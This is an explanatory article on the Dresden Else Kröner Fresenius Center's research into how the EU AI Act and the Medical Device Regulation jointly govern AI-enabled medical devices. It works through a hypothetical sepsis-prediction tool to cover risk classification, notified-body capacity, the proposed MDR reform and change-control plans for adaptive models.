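# Else Kröner Fresenius Center research on the EU AI Act and medical device regulation

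## The Dresden group and the two laws it studies

The Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health is a research centre at TU Dresden and its university hospital in eastern Germany. One of its groups studies how European Union law governs medical software, especially software with artificial intelligence (AI). Two laws matter most here. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers the safety and performance of medical devices, including software. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI in all sectors. A medical device that is or contains an AI system (an AI-enabled medical device) can fall under both laws, and the group's papers largely concern this overlap.

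### The centre and its authors

The centre dates from September 2019 and receives about 40 million euros over ten years from the Else Kröner Fresenius Foundation, according to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025). Stephen Gilbert is its Professor of Medical Device Regulatory Science and leads the research group of the same name. Oscar Freyer, a research associate in Gilbert's team, is the lead author of the papers from 2025 onwards. Jakob Kather, Professor of Clinical Artificial Intelligence and an oncologist at the Dresden hospital, co-wrote the 2025 paper on AI agents. These are systems that combine a model with tools and memory to pursue a goal over several steps.

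The main papers, by date:

- October 2021: Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, called for detailed EU rules on software that keeps learning after sale.
- May 2024: Gilbert (2024), in *The EU passes the AI Act and its implications for digital medicine*, thought the AI Act necessary and its effect on medicine still unclear.
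- July 2025: Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert, in *Overcoming Regulatory Barriers to the Implementation of AI Agents in Healthcare*, argued that present device law does not fit autonomous agents.
- March 2026: Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, sorted intensive-care AI into five types and showed where regulation gets harder.
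- November 2026: Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, assessed the European Commission's plan to amend the MDR.

These papers are viewpoints, comments and perspectives. The authors compare legal texts with what the technology does and argue for changes. They present little original data, and in the November 2026 Comment they state that they generated no datasets. The exception is an April 2026 study, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, in which Freyer, Buch and colleagues searched for AI devices intended for intensive care. They found 36 on sale, 15 of them in the EU and 27 in the United States, with six in both markets. Readers can check the group's legal interpretations against the statutes, but its claims about cost, delay and withdrawn products rest mostly on other people's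 surveys and reviews.

Affiliations matter when weighing the arguments. In 2021 Gilbert worked both at the centre and at Ada Health, a Berlin company that makes a symptom-assessment app, and several co-authors of that year's paper also came from health-technology firms. Staff of Philips, which makes medical devices, and of Axon Lawyers, an Amsterdam law firm, helped write the November 2026 Comment. People in those jobs know the approval process first-hand, but manufacturers also stand to gain from lighter rules. The Comment nevertheless warns that some of the proposed relaxations, such as looser conditions for software that hospitals build themselves, could leave products in use for years without independent scrutiny.

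### From intended purpose to CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that reads a hospital patient's vital signs and health records and warns staff when the patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next few hours.

Whether the MDR applies depends on the product's intended purpose. The regulation lists the purposes that make something a medical device, including diagnosing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease. The manufacturer sets the purpose through the label, instructions for use, sales material and clinical evaluation. A company therefore can't disclaim a medical use on the label and then advertise one on its website.

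The usual starting point for software is the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), on which all member states sit. The guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised edition in June 2025. Software must have a medical purpose to count as a device, even if its failure could hurt patients. This excludes programs for invoicing or staff planning. Programs that only pool data about populations are also excluded, because the software has to act for the benefit of individual patients. A dashboard that counts sepsis cases per ward each month would therefore stay outside the MDR, while the warning tool is a device because it predicts disease in a particular patient.

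In the EU, the MDR covers decision-support software even when a clinician makes the final judgement, because the software has a medical purpose. US law exempts some software of this kind. Other cases are less clear. In their March 2026 perspective, Freyer and colleagues count software that predicts a patient's length of stay among the administrative tools that would typically not be devices, but later in the article they treat it as fairly clearly a device. If specialists can classify the same function both ways, a small company may well struggle to classify it.

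The next step is the risk class. There are four, I, IIa, IIb and III, and they depend on the intended purpose and the inherent risks of the device, as Fimea's *Intended purpose and classification*, a guide from the Finnish regulator, explains. For software the central provision is Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, which the website Lexaris reproduces. The MDR reform proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would rewrite this rule, but legislators have not adopted it. The current version works like this:

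| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitors vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
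| Anything else | I |

Where several lines fit, the strictest one applies. Read literally, this points to Class III for the sepsis tool, because a missed warning can delay antibiotics and the patient can die.

The software guidance allows a lower class. It considers both the seriousness of the patient's condition and how much the software's information contributes to the decision. For a critical condition, software that only informs care belongs in Class IIa, software that drives care in Class IIb, and software that itself makes the diagnosis or determines the treatment in Class III. In their April 2026 count, Freyer and colleagues list BIAlert Sepsis, which gives hospital staff real-time alerts for the early detection and prediction of sepsis, as Class IIa under the MDR. They could not establish the class of NAVOY, another sepsis predictor on the EU market. One product is weak evidence of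 how the rule works in practice, and the way its maker worded the intended purpose may have determined its class, but it makes Class IIa a reasonable assumption for the hypothetical tool.

Makers of devices in Class IIa or above need a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries designate to carry out conformity assessments, which show that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. Makers of most Class I devices do this assessment and declare conformity themselves. For the higher classes, the notified body examines the maker's quality management system (its procedures for design, testing and correction), the technical documentation and the clinical evidence. For example, a company that says its software predicts sepsis six hours ahead needs clinical evidence for that claim. Without it, the product may not carry the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. No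 central EU agency approves devices, unlike in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides.

After sale, the company still has to collect data on how the device performs in use, report serious incidents and correct faults, and the notified body returns for audits. Gilbert and colleagues discuss a case that shows why this matters for sepsis software: the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction model inside a widely used electronic health record system. Its developers had data from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals used it, yet an outside validation found that it identified the onset of sepsis poorly. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that regular updates based on monitoring after sale would greatly increase patient safety. That conclusion is their judgement, since the validation tested how well the model predicted sepsis, not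 whether closer monitoring would have fixed it.

### How the AI Act makes a device high-risk

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices and are subject to the strictest rules of any permitted use.

Medical devices enter the high-risk category mainly through Article 6(1) and Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The MDR is in Section A of that list, where the high-risk duties apply directly. Article 6(1) sets two conditions (European Commission, *Article 6*). The AI system must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. For medical devices, a notified body carries out this assessment (MDCG, 2025).

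The sepsis tool meets both conditions because it is itself a medical device and, as a Class IIa product, needs assessment by a notified body. Its classification under Rule 11 therefore determines both how the MDR treats it and whether the AI Act's heavy duties apply. A Class I product does not incur those duties by this route. One example from the April 2026 count is aiOS, a platform hospitals use to manage AI tools. It is listed as Class I, so it would normally not need a notified body.

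The conditions for high-risk AI in Article 6(1) are narrower than several accounts suggest. Gilbert and colleagues, working from the 2021 draft, wrote that the high-risk category covered all use of AI in medical devices. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Aboy, Minssen and Vayena (2024), three scholars outside the Dresden group, described AI in a device as high-risk even where it is a minor sub-component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the conditions in July 2026 by specifying that AI serving only convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

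Gilbert's 2024 article contains a different error, which has practical consequences. In a table of disputes from the Act's negotiation, Gilbert places the definition of high-risk AI in Annex III and describes it as covering any healthcare AI for diagnosis or therapy. Annex III is a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. It covers a few health uses, such as emergency patient triage, but devices ordinarily qualify as high-risk through Annex I, where classification depends on whether a notified body is involved. Gilbert wrote before the final text appeared in the Official Journal, but renumbering doesn't explain the error, since Annex III had the same function in the 2021 draft.

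Gilbert lists four kinds of AI that legislators exempted from the high-risk category, including systems for narrow procedural tasks and systems that only improve work a person has already finished. The mistake matters because, under Article 6(3), these exceptions apply only to Annex III systems. The maker of the sepsis tool could not use them by arguing that the software only prepares a doctor's assessment. In its later papers, the group describes the route correctly and ties high-risk status to the notified body or to Class IIa and above.

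### What the sepsis tool's maker then has to do

Aboy and colleagues set out the duties that follow. The maker must run a risk management system that covers health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy. It must examine its training, validation and testing data for quantity, suitability and bias, and consider the setting in which people will use the product. A sepsis model trained on records from three American health systems would raise the question of whether those records suit the hospitals using it, because hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record care. The maker must also state how accurate the tool is, by which measures, and what foreseeable circumstances may reduce its accuracy.

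The software must also keep logs automatically, and its design must let people oversee it. For a sepsis alarm, this means that staff can understand a warning and override it. The technical documentation has to describe the architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training method, the computing resources and the test results. Aboy and colleagues consider this substantially more than the FDA requires when it authorises AI devices. The maker also needs a quality management system for the AI and has to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. Hospitals that use the system have obligations too, including human oversight and monitoring.

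Much of this resembles what the MDR already requires, and the AI Act lets a company keep one technical file and one quality management system for both laws. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, and a single CE mark covers both laws. For now the sepsis tool has to meet only the MDR's requirements on these points, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for devices to 2 August 2028.

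The AI Act also sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models. If the sepsis tool ran on another company's model, that company would have to meet the technical documentation and transparency requirements for the model, while the tool's maker would remain responsible for the medical device.

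## Overlapping rules, conformity assessment and notified-body capacity

From August 2028, the maker of the sepsis tool will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the MDR. People who work on medical AI disagree about whether the AI Act adds protection or mostly paperwork. Legislators settled the matter for now in July 2026, but another bill before them could reverse that decision.

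### The case for a cross-sector law and the case against

Gilbert called a cross-sector AI law essential in 2024 because AI itself crosses sectors. Medical software increasingly interacts with drugs that adapt to the patient at the bedside, and phones and wearables link medical AI with wellness apps. A law about devices alone would not cover those links. But Gilbert thought the AI Act could protect patients and still encourage new products only if the bodies that apply it reacted quickly and flexibly to problems. In Gilbert's view, earlier EU laws on digital medicine had fallen far short on innovation.

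By January 2025 Gilbert was reassuring manufacturers. At a conference in Munich, as Clinical Trials Arena reported, Gilbert told companies already working under the MDR to expect "more of the same", with more emphasis on data transparency and fairness. They should still start early and build new standards into their quality systems as these appeared. (The deadline Gilbert gave, August 2027, has since moved by a year.)

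If the AI Act requires nearly the same work as the MDR, it adds little burden, but there is also little reason to require the work twice. Industry critics draw the second conclusion, and many of them wanted the EU to adapt the device laws instead of adding a general AI law. Olbrechts (2026) makes this argument for MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company that sells AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already show under the MDR that the product is clinically valid, manage its safety over its lifetime and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts argues that the risk to the patient comes from the device as a whole, so the people who assess the device should assess the AI too. The proposal would keep the AI duties but write them into the MDR and check them there.

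The AI Act already lets the device's notified body check compliance with both laws in one procedure, so Olbrechts overstates the risk of a separate conformity pathway for the AI component. The manufacturer still has to meet two sets of requirements, however, and a single assessment doesn't reconcile them where they differ. For example, two laws can define risk management differently.

### What guidance could not fix

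The EU first tried to ease the overlap with MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board issued in 2025. It explains how manufacturers can include the AI Act's requirements in the device assessment. In the November 2026 Comment, Freyer and colleagues explain that the overlap remained because the guidance is not binding and a company that passes the combined assessment still has to meet every requirement of both laws. A May 2025 draft that appears to be an early version of the guidance, put online by the industry association Pharma Deutschland (2025), describes the two laws as applying simultaneously.

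Complaints about the overlap are common in academic writing. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 articles published between 2018 and 2025, selected from 4,110 records in four databases, and identified 261 challenges and 113 recommendations. Sixty-two of these articles reported problems with the regulatory framework, more than for any other topic. The problems included differences between the MDR and the AI Act in their approaches to risk management and to monitoring after sale. They also included a lack of harmonised standards for AI devices. Companies normally use these technical standards to demonstrate conformity.

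These numbers measure how often the articles raise each topic, not how much harm it causes. To rank the topics, the reviewers counted the challenges under each one and the articles that raised it, rescaled both counts from 0 to 1, and averaged them. A problem that many authors mention in passing can therefore outrank one that a single author documents with delayed treatments or injured patients. The sample also leans towards universities, which had at least one affiliated author on 88.6% of the articles, and it ends in December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus changed the law. The review is good evidence that scholars find the framework confusing, but it can't establish how much the confusion costs or whether patients are worse off.

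### Section B or delegated acts

Two legal routes could cut the duplication, and both depend on Annex I of the AI Act, which has two lists, Sections A and B. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, makers of Section A products must comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties and their own product law in parallel, while makers of Section B products face AI requirements only once legislators or the Commission have added them to the product law.

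The MDR reform proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The sepsis tool would still be classified as high-risk, but the high-risk duties would not apply to it directly until they were added to the MDR. DIGITALEUROPE maintains that all the duties would remain and only the procedure would change, but that would require the MDR to contain them already, which it does not.

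Opponents focus on that gap. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Health Action International on a similar plan in Parliament, warned that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations, and said that copying the requirements into the MDR would not solve the problem. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to drop the move. Failing that, it asks them to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the MDR, along with Article 26, which covers the duties of hospitals and other users.

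The doctors' second option is close to what Olbrechts wants, which is also to put the Act's main high-risk provisions into the MDR, with clear dates. Olbrechts concedes that relying on later acts and standards could create a period in which neither regime clearly applies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the new rules must be in place before the old ones stop applying.

TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical testing companies, objects to any exit from the AI Act. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, a statement of 30 September 2026, it accuses reformers of using the fight against bureaucracy as a pretext for removing AI rules that Parliament and the Council had agreed to keep as recently as May. The best reason for its position is that duties in the AI Act bind manufacturers directly and don't depend on a later rewrite of device law. Some TÜV companies, including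 TÜV SÜD, work as notified bodies and earn money from conformity assessments. But they would probably keep that work if the same requirements moved into the MDR, and would lose part of it only if requirements disappeared, which is what the association says it fears.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament had voted by a large majority to move the device laws to Section B as part of its position on the Digital Omnibus. Medical Device Network reported that Gilbert welcomed the idea of bringing the AI rules into the MDR, but with the "major caveat" that it was unclear when, or whether, this would happen. His position is compatible with his 2024 defence of a cross-sector law, provided the AI duties do reach devices through the MDR.

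The Omnibus did not move medical devices to Section B. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the Council insisted on parallel requirements and prevailed in the deal of 7 May. Industrial AI got an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. Freyer and colleagues write that Parliament and the Council rejected Section B, which is accurate for the final text but leaves out how divided the two institutions were.

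The Digital Omnibus, as enacted in July 2026, keeps devices in Section A and offers relief in two other ways. It delays the high-risk duties for devices until 2 August 2028. It also allows the Commission to use delegated acts (secondary laws adopted under powers granted by Parliament and the Council) to limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection stays the same. Each act must specify the systems and duties concerned, the conditions, and how far the limitation goes. The deadline for these acts is 2 August 2027, which leaves manufacturers a year to adjust before the duties start.

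Freyer and colleagues point out that none of this relief is automatic. The sepsis tool's maker might hope to avoid a second set of rules on monitoring after sale, since the MDR already requires such monitoring, but would have a harder time arguing that device law fully covers fundamental rights. If the Commission adopts too few delegated acts under the Omnibus, manufacturers carry both sets of duties, while under Section B patients lose the AI-specific protections if nobody updates the MDR. Freyer and colleagues say that Section B could reduce dual regulation structurally and that the Omnibus can do so selectively, but they recommend neither.

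### Where the MDR reform stands

The Commission presented its proposal on 16 December 2025. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for Parliament's research service, summarises the evaluation behind it, which found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays in getting devices to patients. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body, welcomed the proposal in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. After losing on the Omnibus, MedTech Europe named the proposal as its next chance to win a single pathway.

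Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*). The TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, so the dispute over Section B has continued after the Omnibus. The vote doesn't change the law, because Parliament and the Council, which decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025), still have to adopt a common text. Freyer and colleagues, whose Comment covers events up to 26 August, thought adoption likely in 2027 or 2028 but considered it possible that legislators would delay, drop or heavily revise the reform.

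### Why Class I would stay rare

The proposal would change much more than Annex I. For software, the most important change is to Rule 11, which currently puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The Commission wants software to start at Class I and move to a higher class when it informs or drives clinical decisions in more serious situations.

Freyer and colleagues think this relief would rarely apply. Where it did, it would reduce duties under both laws, because the AI Act's high-risk category depends on the notified body. On their reading of the proposed wording, software that merely informs care in a serious or critical situation is already in Class IIa, and non-serious situations also lead to Class IIa, which leaves little for Class I. Rule 3.5 assigns a device the highest class that fits, which pushes borderline products into higher classes. The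 sepsis tool would stay in at least Class IIa, since sepsis is a critical condition. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a German digital-industry position paper, similarly warns that the design of Rule 11 risks systematically moving software into higher classes.

The second objection concerns the line between informing a decision and driving it, which specialists already draw in different places. Today a mistake usually puts a product in the wrong class, but one that a notified body examines anyway. Under the new wording, the line would also matter at the edge of Class I, where a mistake could mean that no notified body examines the product. The proposal would let manufacturers and notified bodies ask national authorities to rule on disputes, and the authorities could consult an expert panel.

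Freyer and colleagues also think the rule's view of risk is outdated. It follows a 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, based on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's information matters to the decision. The forum's 2025 guidance adds factors such as the software's autonomy, its explainability, its users and setting, and how the manufacturer manages changes. Freyer and colleagues want legislators to specify what remains in Class I, and the Commission and the MDCG to use the newer factors when they explain the rule.

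The paper concludes that the revision would have the opposite of its intended effect, but its argument shows only that few products would gain and that the new boundary could cause trouble. It gives no example of software that would move to a higher class.

### Faster review and wider evidence

The proposal creates a breakthrough pathway for highly innovative devices. A manufacturer would have to show that its device has a significant positive impact, either by performing substantially better than existing devices or by meeting an unmet need. After an expert panel reviewed the device, the notified body would prioritize it and examine the evidence in stages as it arrived, and the manufacturer would get scientific and regulatory advice.

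Freyer and colleagues see poor coordination as the pathway's weakness. The panel advises and the notified body assesses, largely as separate steps, so a company could follow the panel's advice on a trial and then find that the notified body wants something else. A draft report in Parliament would partly address this by letting the notified body join the panel's discussions. The pathway also ends at the CE mark, so member states would still decide separately whether to pay for the device, and a hospital may not buy an approved sepsis tool that nobody reimburses. Freyer and colleagues recommend a joint plan for advice and review, with published eligibility criteria and performance metrics. They note that the FDA's experience with a comparable programme has been mixed.

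The proposal would also widen what counts as clinical data. At present, the data must come from clinical investigations, peer-reviewed literature or monitoring after sale. The new definition would add scientific literature that has not been peer-reviewed, although it is unclear whether this includes preprints. Manufacturers would have more freedom to demonstrate safety and performance from non-clinical data alone, including computer simulation.

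Freyer and colleagues welcome this for AI devices, since a conventional randomised trial may be impractical or a poor way to measure an algorithm. They also admit that weaker evidence could let through products that don't work, especially in the higher risk classes. The Epic Sepsis Model's poor performance in external validation is a reason to take that risk seriously. Freyer and colleagues ask the Commission and the MDCG to set quality criteria for the new kinds of evidence and to say how much weight each should carry. Without such criteria, one notified body might accept a simulation that another rejects.

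### Software that hospitals build themselves

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts hospitals that make devices for their own use from the usual conformity assessment. They may not sell the device or transfer it to another legal entity, and the exemption applies only while no equivalent product is on the market. A hospital that trained its own sepsis model would in principle lose the exemption once a company sold an equivalent.

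The reform would loosen these terms. Hospitals could pass devices to other health institutions for reasons of public health, patient safety or patient health, and could keep using a device for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. Freyer and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a hospital is more likely to invest in its own development team if it knows it can use the results.

They also describe how the exemption could become so broad that the rule has little effect. Patient health is one ground for a transfer, but every medical device serves patient health by definition, so this ground excludes almost nothing. A developer can add a feature to software and claim that no equivalent exists. A technology company could also supply its product through a hospital's quality system and reach patients without a conformity assessment of its own. Together, these steps would allow a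 sepsis model to spread across many hospitals for a decade without the scrutiny that a competitor's commercial product must undergo. The draft report in Parliament would go further by removing the public declaration that hospitals now make about such devices.

The Center's researchers recommend that oversight be proportionate to risk and that a hospital have real control over what it calls its own device. This is one of their more persuasive criticisms because it follows from the text of the conditions and doesn't depend on disputed cost figures.

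### How strong is the evidence on capacity?

The breakthrough pathway will speed things up only if notified bodies have the staff for it. Freyer and colleagues refer to "existing capacity constraints" but don't say how many notified bodies there are, how many applications they receive, how many certificates they issue or how long a review takes. Their Comment therefore doesn't show whether the constraint is severe or easing.

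Their evidence for the wider damage consists mainly of manufacturers' reports. For cancelled or delayed launches, withdrawn products and companies considering leaving the EU, they cite a 2026 study of digital health manufacturers by Svempe, MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, a literature review and an article in the newspaper *Die Zeit*. Manufacturers know what a delay costs them, but a trade association is not neutral when it surveys its own industry. Such reports are also limited as evidence on capacity, because a review can take long when the notified body is short of staff, when the rules require more evidence, or when the manufacturer submitted an incomplete file. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and even a large gap between the numbers of applications and certificates would not show which one was responsible.

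There is even less evidence on AI expertise, but the two sides largely agree about it. Olbrechts concedes that not every notified body has the specialist skills needed to assess AI devices, and calls for investment and for AI-specific criteria when countries designate these bodies. Germany's notified bodies have drawn up a shared checklist for AI devices with help from TÜV SÜD, according to PresseBox. A checklist can make reviews more consistent, but it doesn't increase the number of reviewers.

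Designation is a separate bottleneck. ZVEI's *AI Act und MDR/IVDR* (2025), a letter from the German electrical and digital industry association to the health ministry, pointed out that notified bodies under the MDR also need designation under the AI Act. Gilbert reassured companies that they could use the same notified body for both laws, but they can do so only once that body has its second designation, which manufacturers cannot speed up, however good their files are. Moving devices to Section B might remove this step, but notified bodies would still need people who can judge a training dataset.

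Freyer and colleagues want the EU's device database, EUDAMED, to link each product with its certificates, clinical evidence, software versions and later changes, and to identify AI devices as a category. If the records also included application and certification dates, researchers could measure how long AI devices wait for certification compared with other software, instead of relying on companies' own reports.

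## Medical AI that changes after approval

A prediction model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it. Suppose the sepsis tool was trained on records from 2024. If a hospital then admits older patients, starts antibiotics earlier or buys a laboratory analyser that gives slightly higher readings, its new records will differ from the training records. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift. An adaptive system, which keeps changing after sale, can correct for it.

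The law makes that correction expensive. Freyer and colleagues explain that an update may be a significant change under the MDR or a substantial modification under the AI Act, and can trigger a new conformity assessment. They write that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a fixed model. They don't say how many do so, but *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in Sweden, also describes AI devices on the market as generally locked.

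A locked model avoids reassessment, but its drift may go unnoticed. Afdideh and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues' review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices in the FDA's incident database. A gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so the database can't show it.

### The 2021 case for approving changes in advance

In their October 2021 paper, Gilbert and colleagues argued that device law assumes a maker defines, tests and documents a product before approval and doesn't change its clinical behaviour afterwards. This causes minor problems for a model that the maker retrains occasionally, but major ones for a model that learns in near real time, since a full reassessment generally takes many months. Ordinary quality checks don't solve the problem, because a model can predict badly even if its code has no errors, and clinical follow-up after an update often needs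 months or years to gather enough patients.

The remedy they favoured came from the FDA, which had opened a consultation in 2019 and published an action plan in January 2021. Under that scheme, a manufacturer would submit a "pre-specification" and an "algorithm change protocol" with the device. The pre-specification would set out which changes the manufacturer could make. The protocol would describe, step by step, how the manufacturer would make each change and check that the device remained safe and effective. Any change outside those limits would go through normal approval.

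Gilbert and colleagues considered this a small shift at most, because the regulator would still decide before sale how far the device's clinical behaviour could change. They judged that the scheme would ensure patient safety, provided the regulator was sufficiently involved in overseeing data on real-world performance. Much of their argument depends on that oversight, since a regulator that approves a protocol but never looks at the results can't know whether it worked. The FDA had not yet put the scheme into practice, so Gilbert and colleagues were judging its design without data on outcomes.

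The draft AI Act of April 2021 contained the same idea. A recital said that changes to a learning system should not count as a substantial modification if the provider had determined them in advance and the conformity assessment had covered them, but it didn't explain how to write or check a protocol. Gilbert and colleagues asked the EU for specific guidelines, which the MDCG could publish, on change protocols and on monitoring real-world performance. They also asked for a public consultation like the FDA's. They supported plans to revise the international standard for medical software, but thought standards took too long and drew on too narrow a group of experts. The EU also could not simply copy the American scheme, because the EU had stricter data protection concerns, a less established system for monitoring performance and different public attitudes to AI.

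### What the US and the EU did next

Article 43(4) of the final AI Act keeps the draft's exemption for predetermined changes. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the MDCG applies the same principle to high-risk medical devices. If the initial conformity assessment covered a predetermined change, the device doesn't need a new assessment under the AI Act.

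The consultancy OpenRegulatory points out in a commentary on the MDCG guidance that "substantial modification" is an AI Act concept, so manufacturers need a separate test for the MDR. An update can pass the AI Act test but fail the one for the MDR. Freyer and colleagues write that the AI Act already allows predetermined change control plans, while Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the American plans. These statements are compatible because the AI Act contains an exemption but the MDR has no matching procedure.

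The United States now has a full procedure. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, non-binding guidance issued in December 2024, keeps both parts of the earlier scheme under new names and adds an assessment of the planned changes' benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised a plan with the device, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission. The August 2025 version of the guidance has the same three parts. It also explains when a modification still requires a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

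The 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For each one, the protocol should explain how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The maker should compare every new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses don't build up unnoticed over several updates. If a version fails its preset criteria and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA will also consider automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but it regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests firm limits on their range.

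The American procedure only partly meets the condition that Gilbert and colleagues set in 2021. Manufacturers keep the test results in their own quality systems. When a company next applies, the FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes made in line with the plan. The protocol includes monitoring in real use only "as applicable". The FDA examines the method closely before sale, but may therefore see much less of what happens afterwards.

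A single sentence in the EU's MDR reform proposal would introduce plans for changing a device after approval. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a plan "where appropriate", and the manufacturer could then make the planned changes "without prior information". For other changes, notified bodies would have to distinguish clearly between those that need no report, only a report, or prior approval. MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports streamlining change control and making such distinctions clearer.

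The new clause is in Annex VII of the MDR, which lists requirements for notified bodies, not in Annex IX, which covers conformity assessment and is where Freyer and colleagues place it. Its placement in Annex VII could delay its effect. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), expects a possible time lag because notified bodies would first have to update their procedures or their contracts with manufacturers.

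The clause doesn't specify what a plan must contain or what should happen when an update fails. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews, for which manufacturers would submit a summary of changes and monitoring data. Notified bodies would audit every 24 months instead of every 12 where earlier results justified it. They might therefore learn of a planned update long after hospitals had started using it.

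Freyer and colleagues want the Commission and the MDCG to explain how to implement the plans and to define the evidence, the monitoring and the triggers for reassessment when a software change falls outside a plan. Gilbert and colleagues made a similar request five years earlier.

### Three changes to the sepsis tool

The figures in this example are invented. The sepsis tool is certified for adults, and 40 hospitals use it. At certification, it flagged 82% of patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 90% of those who didn't (its specificity). Two years later, drift has cut its sensitivity to 75%.

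The company considers three changes. It could retrain the model on recent adult records and release the new version only if it reached 80% sensitivity and 88% specificity on patients kept out of the training data. It could extend the tool to children. Or it could let the software in each hospital retrain itself every night on local records.

| Change | MDR now | AI Act high-risk rules, from August 2028 | Plans in the MDR reform proposal |
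|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining above the accuracy floor | May need the notified body's approval | No new assessment if the first one covered the change | Release without prior notice if the plan covers it |
| Extension to children | New assessment | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | Probably outside any plan |
| Nightly learning in each hospital | Approval for every significant update, which is unworkable | Exempt only within limits assessed at the start | Possible only if the notified body accepts fixed limits |

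These results are based on an interpretation of the legal texts, so notified bodies could decide individual cases differently. Change plans are best suited to retraining. Without the MDR reform, though, the company could benefit from Article 43(4) of the AI Act and still have to wait for approval under the MDR.

Children have different normal heart and breathing rates from adults, so evidence from adults can't show that the tool works for them. The Commission's clause does not expressly exclude adding a new patient group through a plan, but a notified body would have little reason to accept such a plan without evidence from that group. The FDA allows a plan to include retraining for a subgroup that the device's approved use already covers, so retraining could improve how a tool approved for all ages performs in children. A plan generally could not extend a tool approved only for adults to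 children.

Nightly learning would produce 1,200 versions in a 30-day month, far more than any reviewer could examine. Article 43(4) was written with learning systems in mind, but it covers only changes that the maker determined in advance. The company could fix the inputs, set a minimum accuracy for every hospital and make the software return to its last acceptable version after a failure. Even then, it would be difficult to check whether the software meets the minimum, because a hospital with two new sepsis cases a night can't tell from them whether sensitivity is still above 80%.

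The joint MDCG guidance describes monitoring after sale as key for devices that continue to learn. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) is a gap analysis that drew on 76 standards and guidance documents. It still lists the lack of guidance on continuously validating adaptive algorithms as an unsolved problem.

### Foreseeable changes and the case for locking

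In their November 2026 Comment, Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but consider them only a partial answer. A plan can include only changes that the maker anticipates when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate changes that early. They say US experience shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept, but they give no figures or examples. In their view, even with plans, there is still a basic conflict between AI that its makers intend to keep evolving and rules designed for devices.

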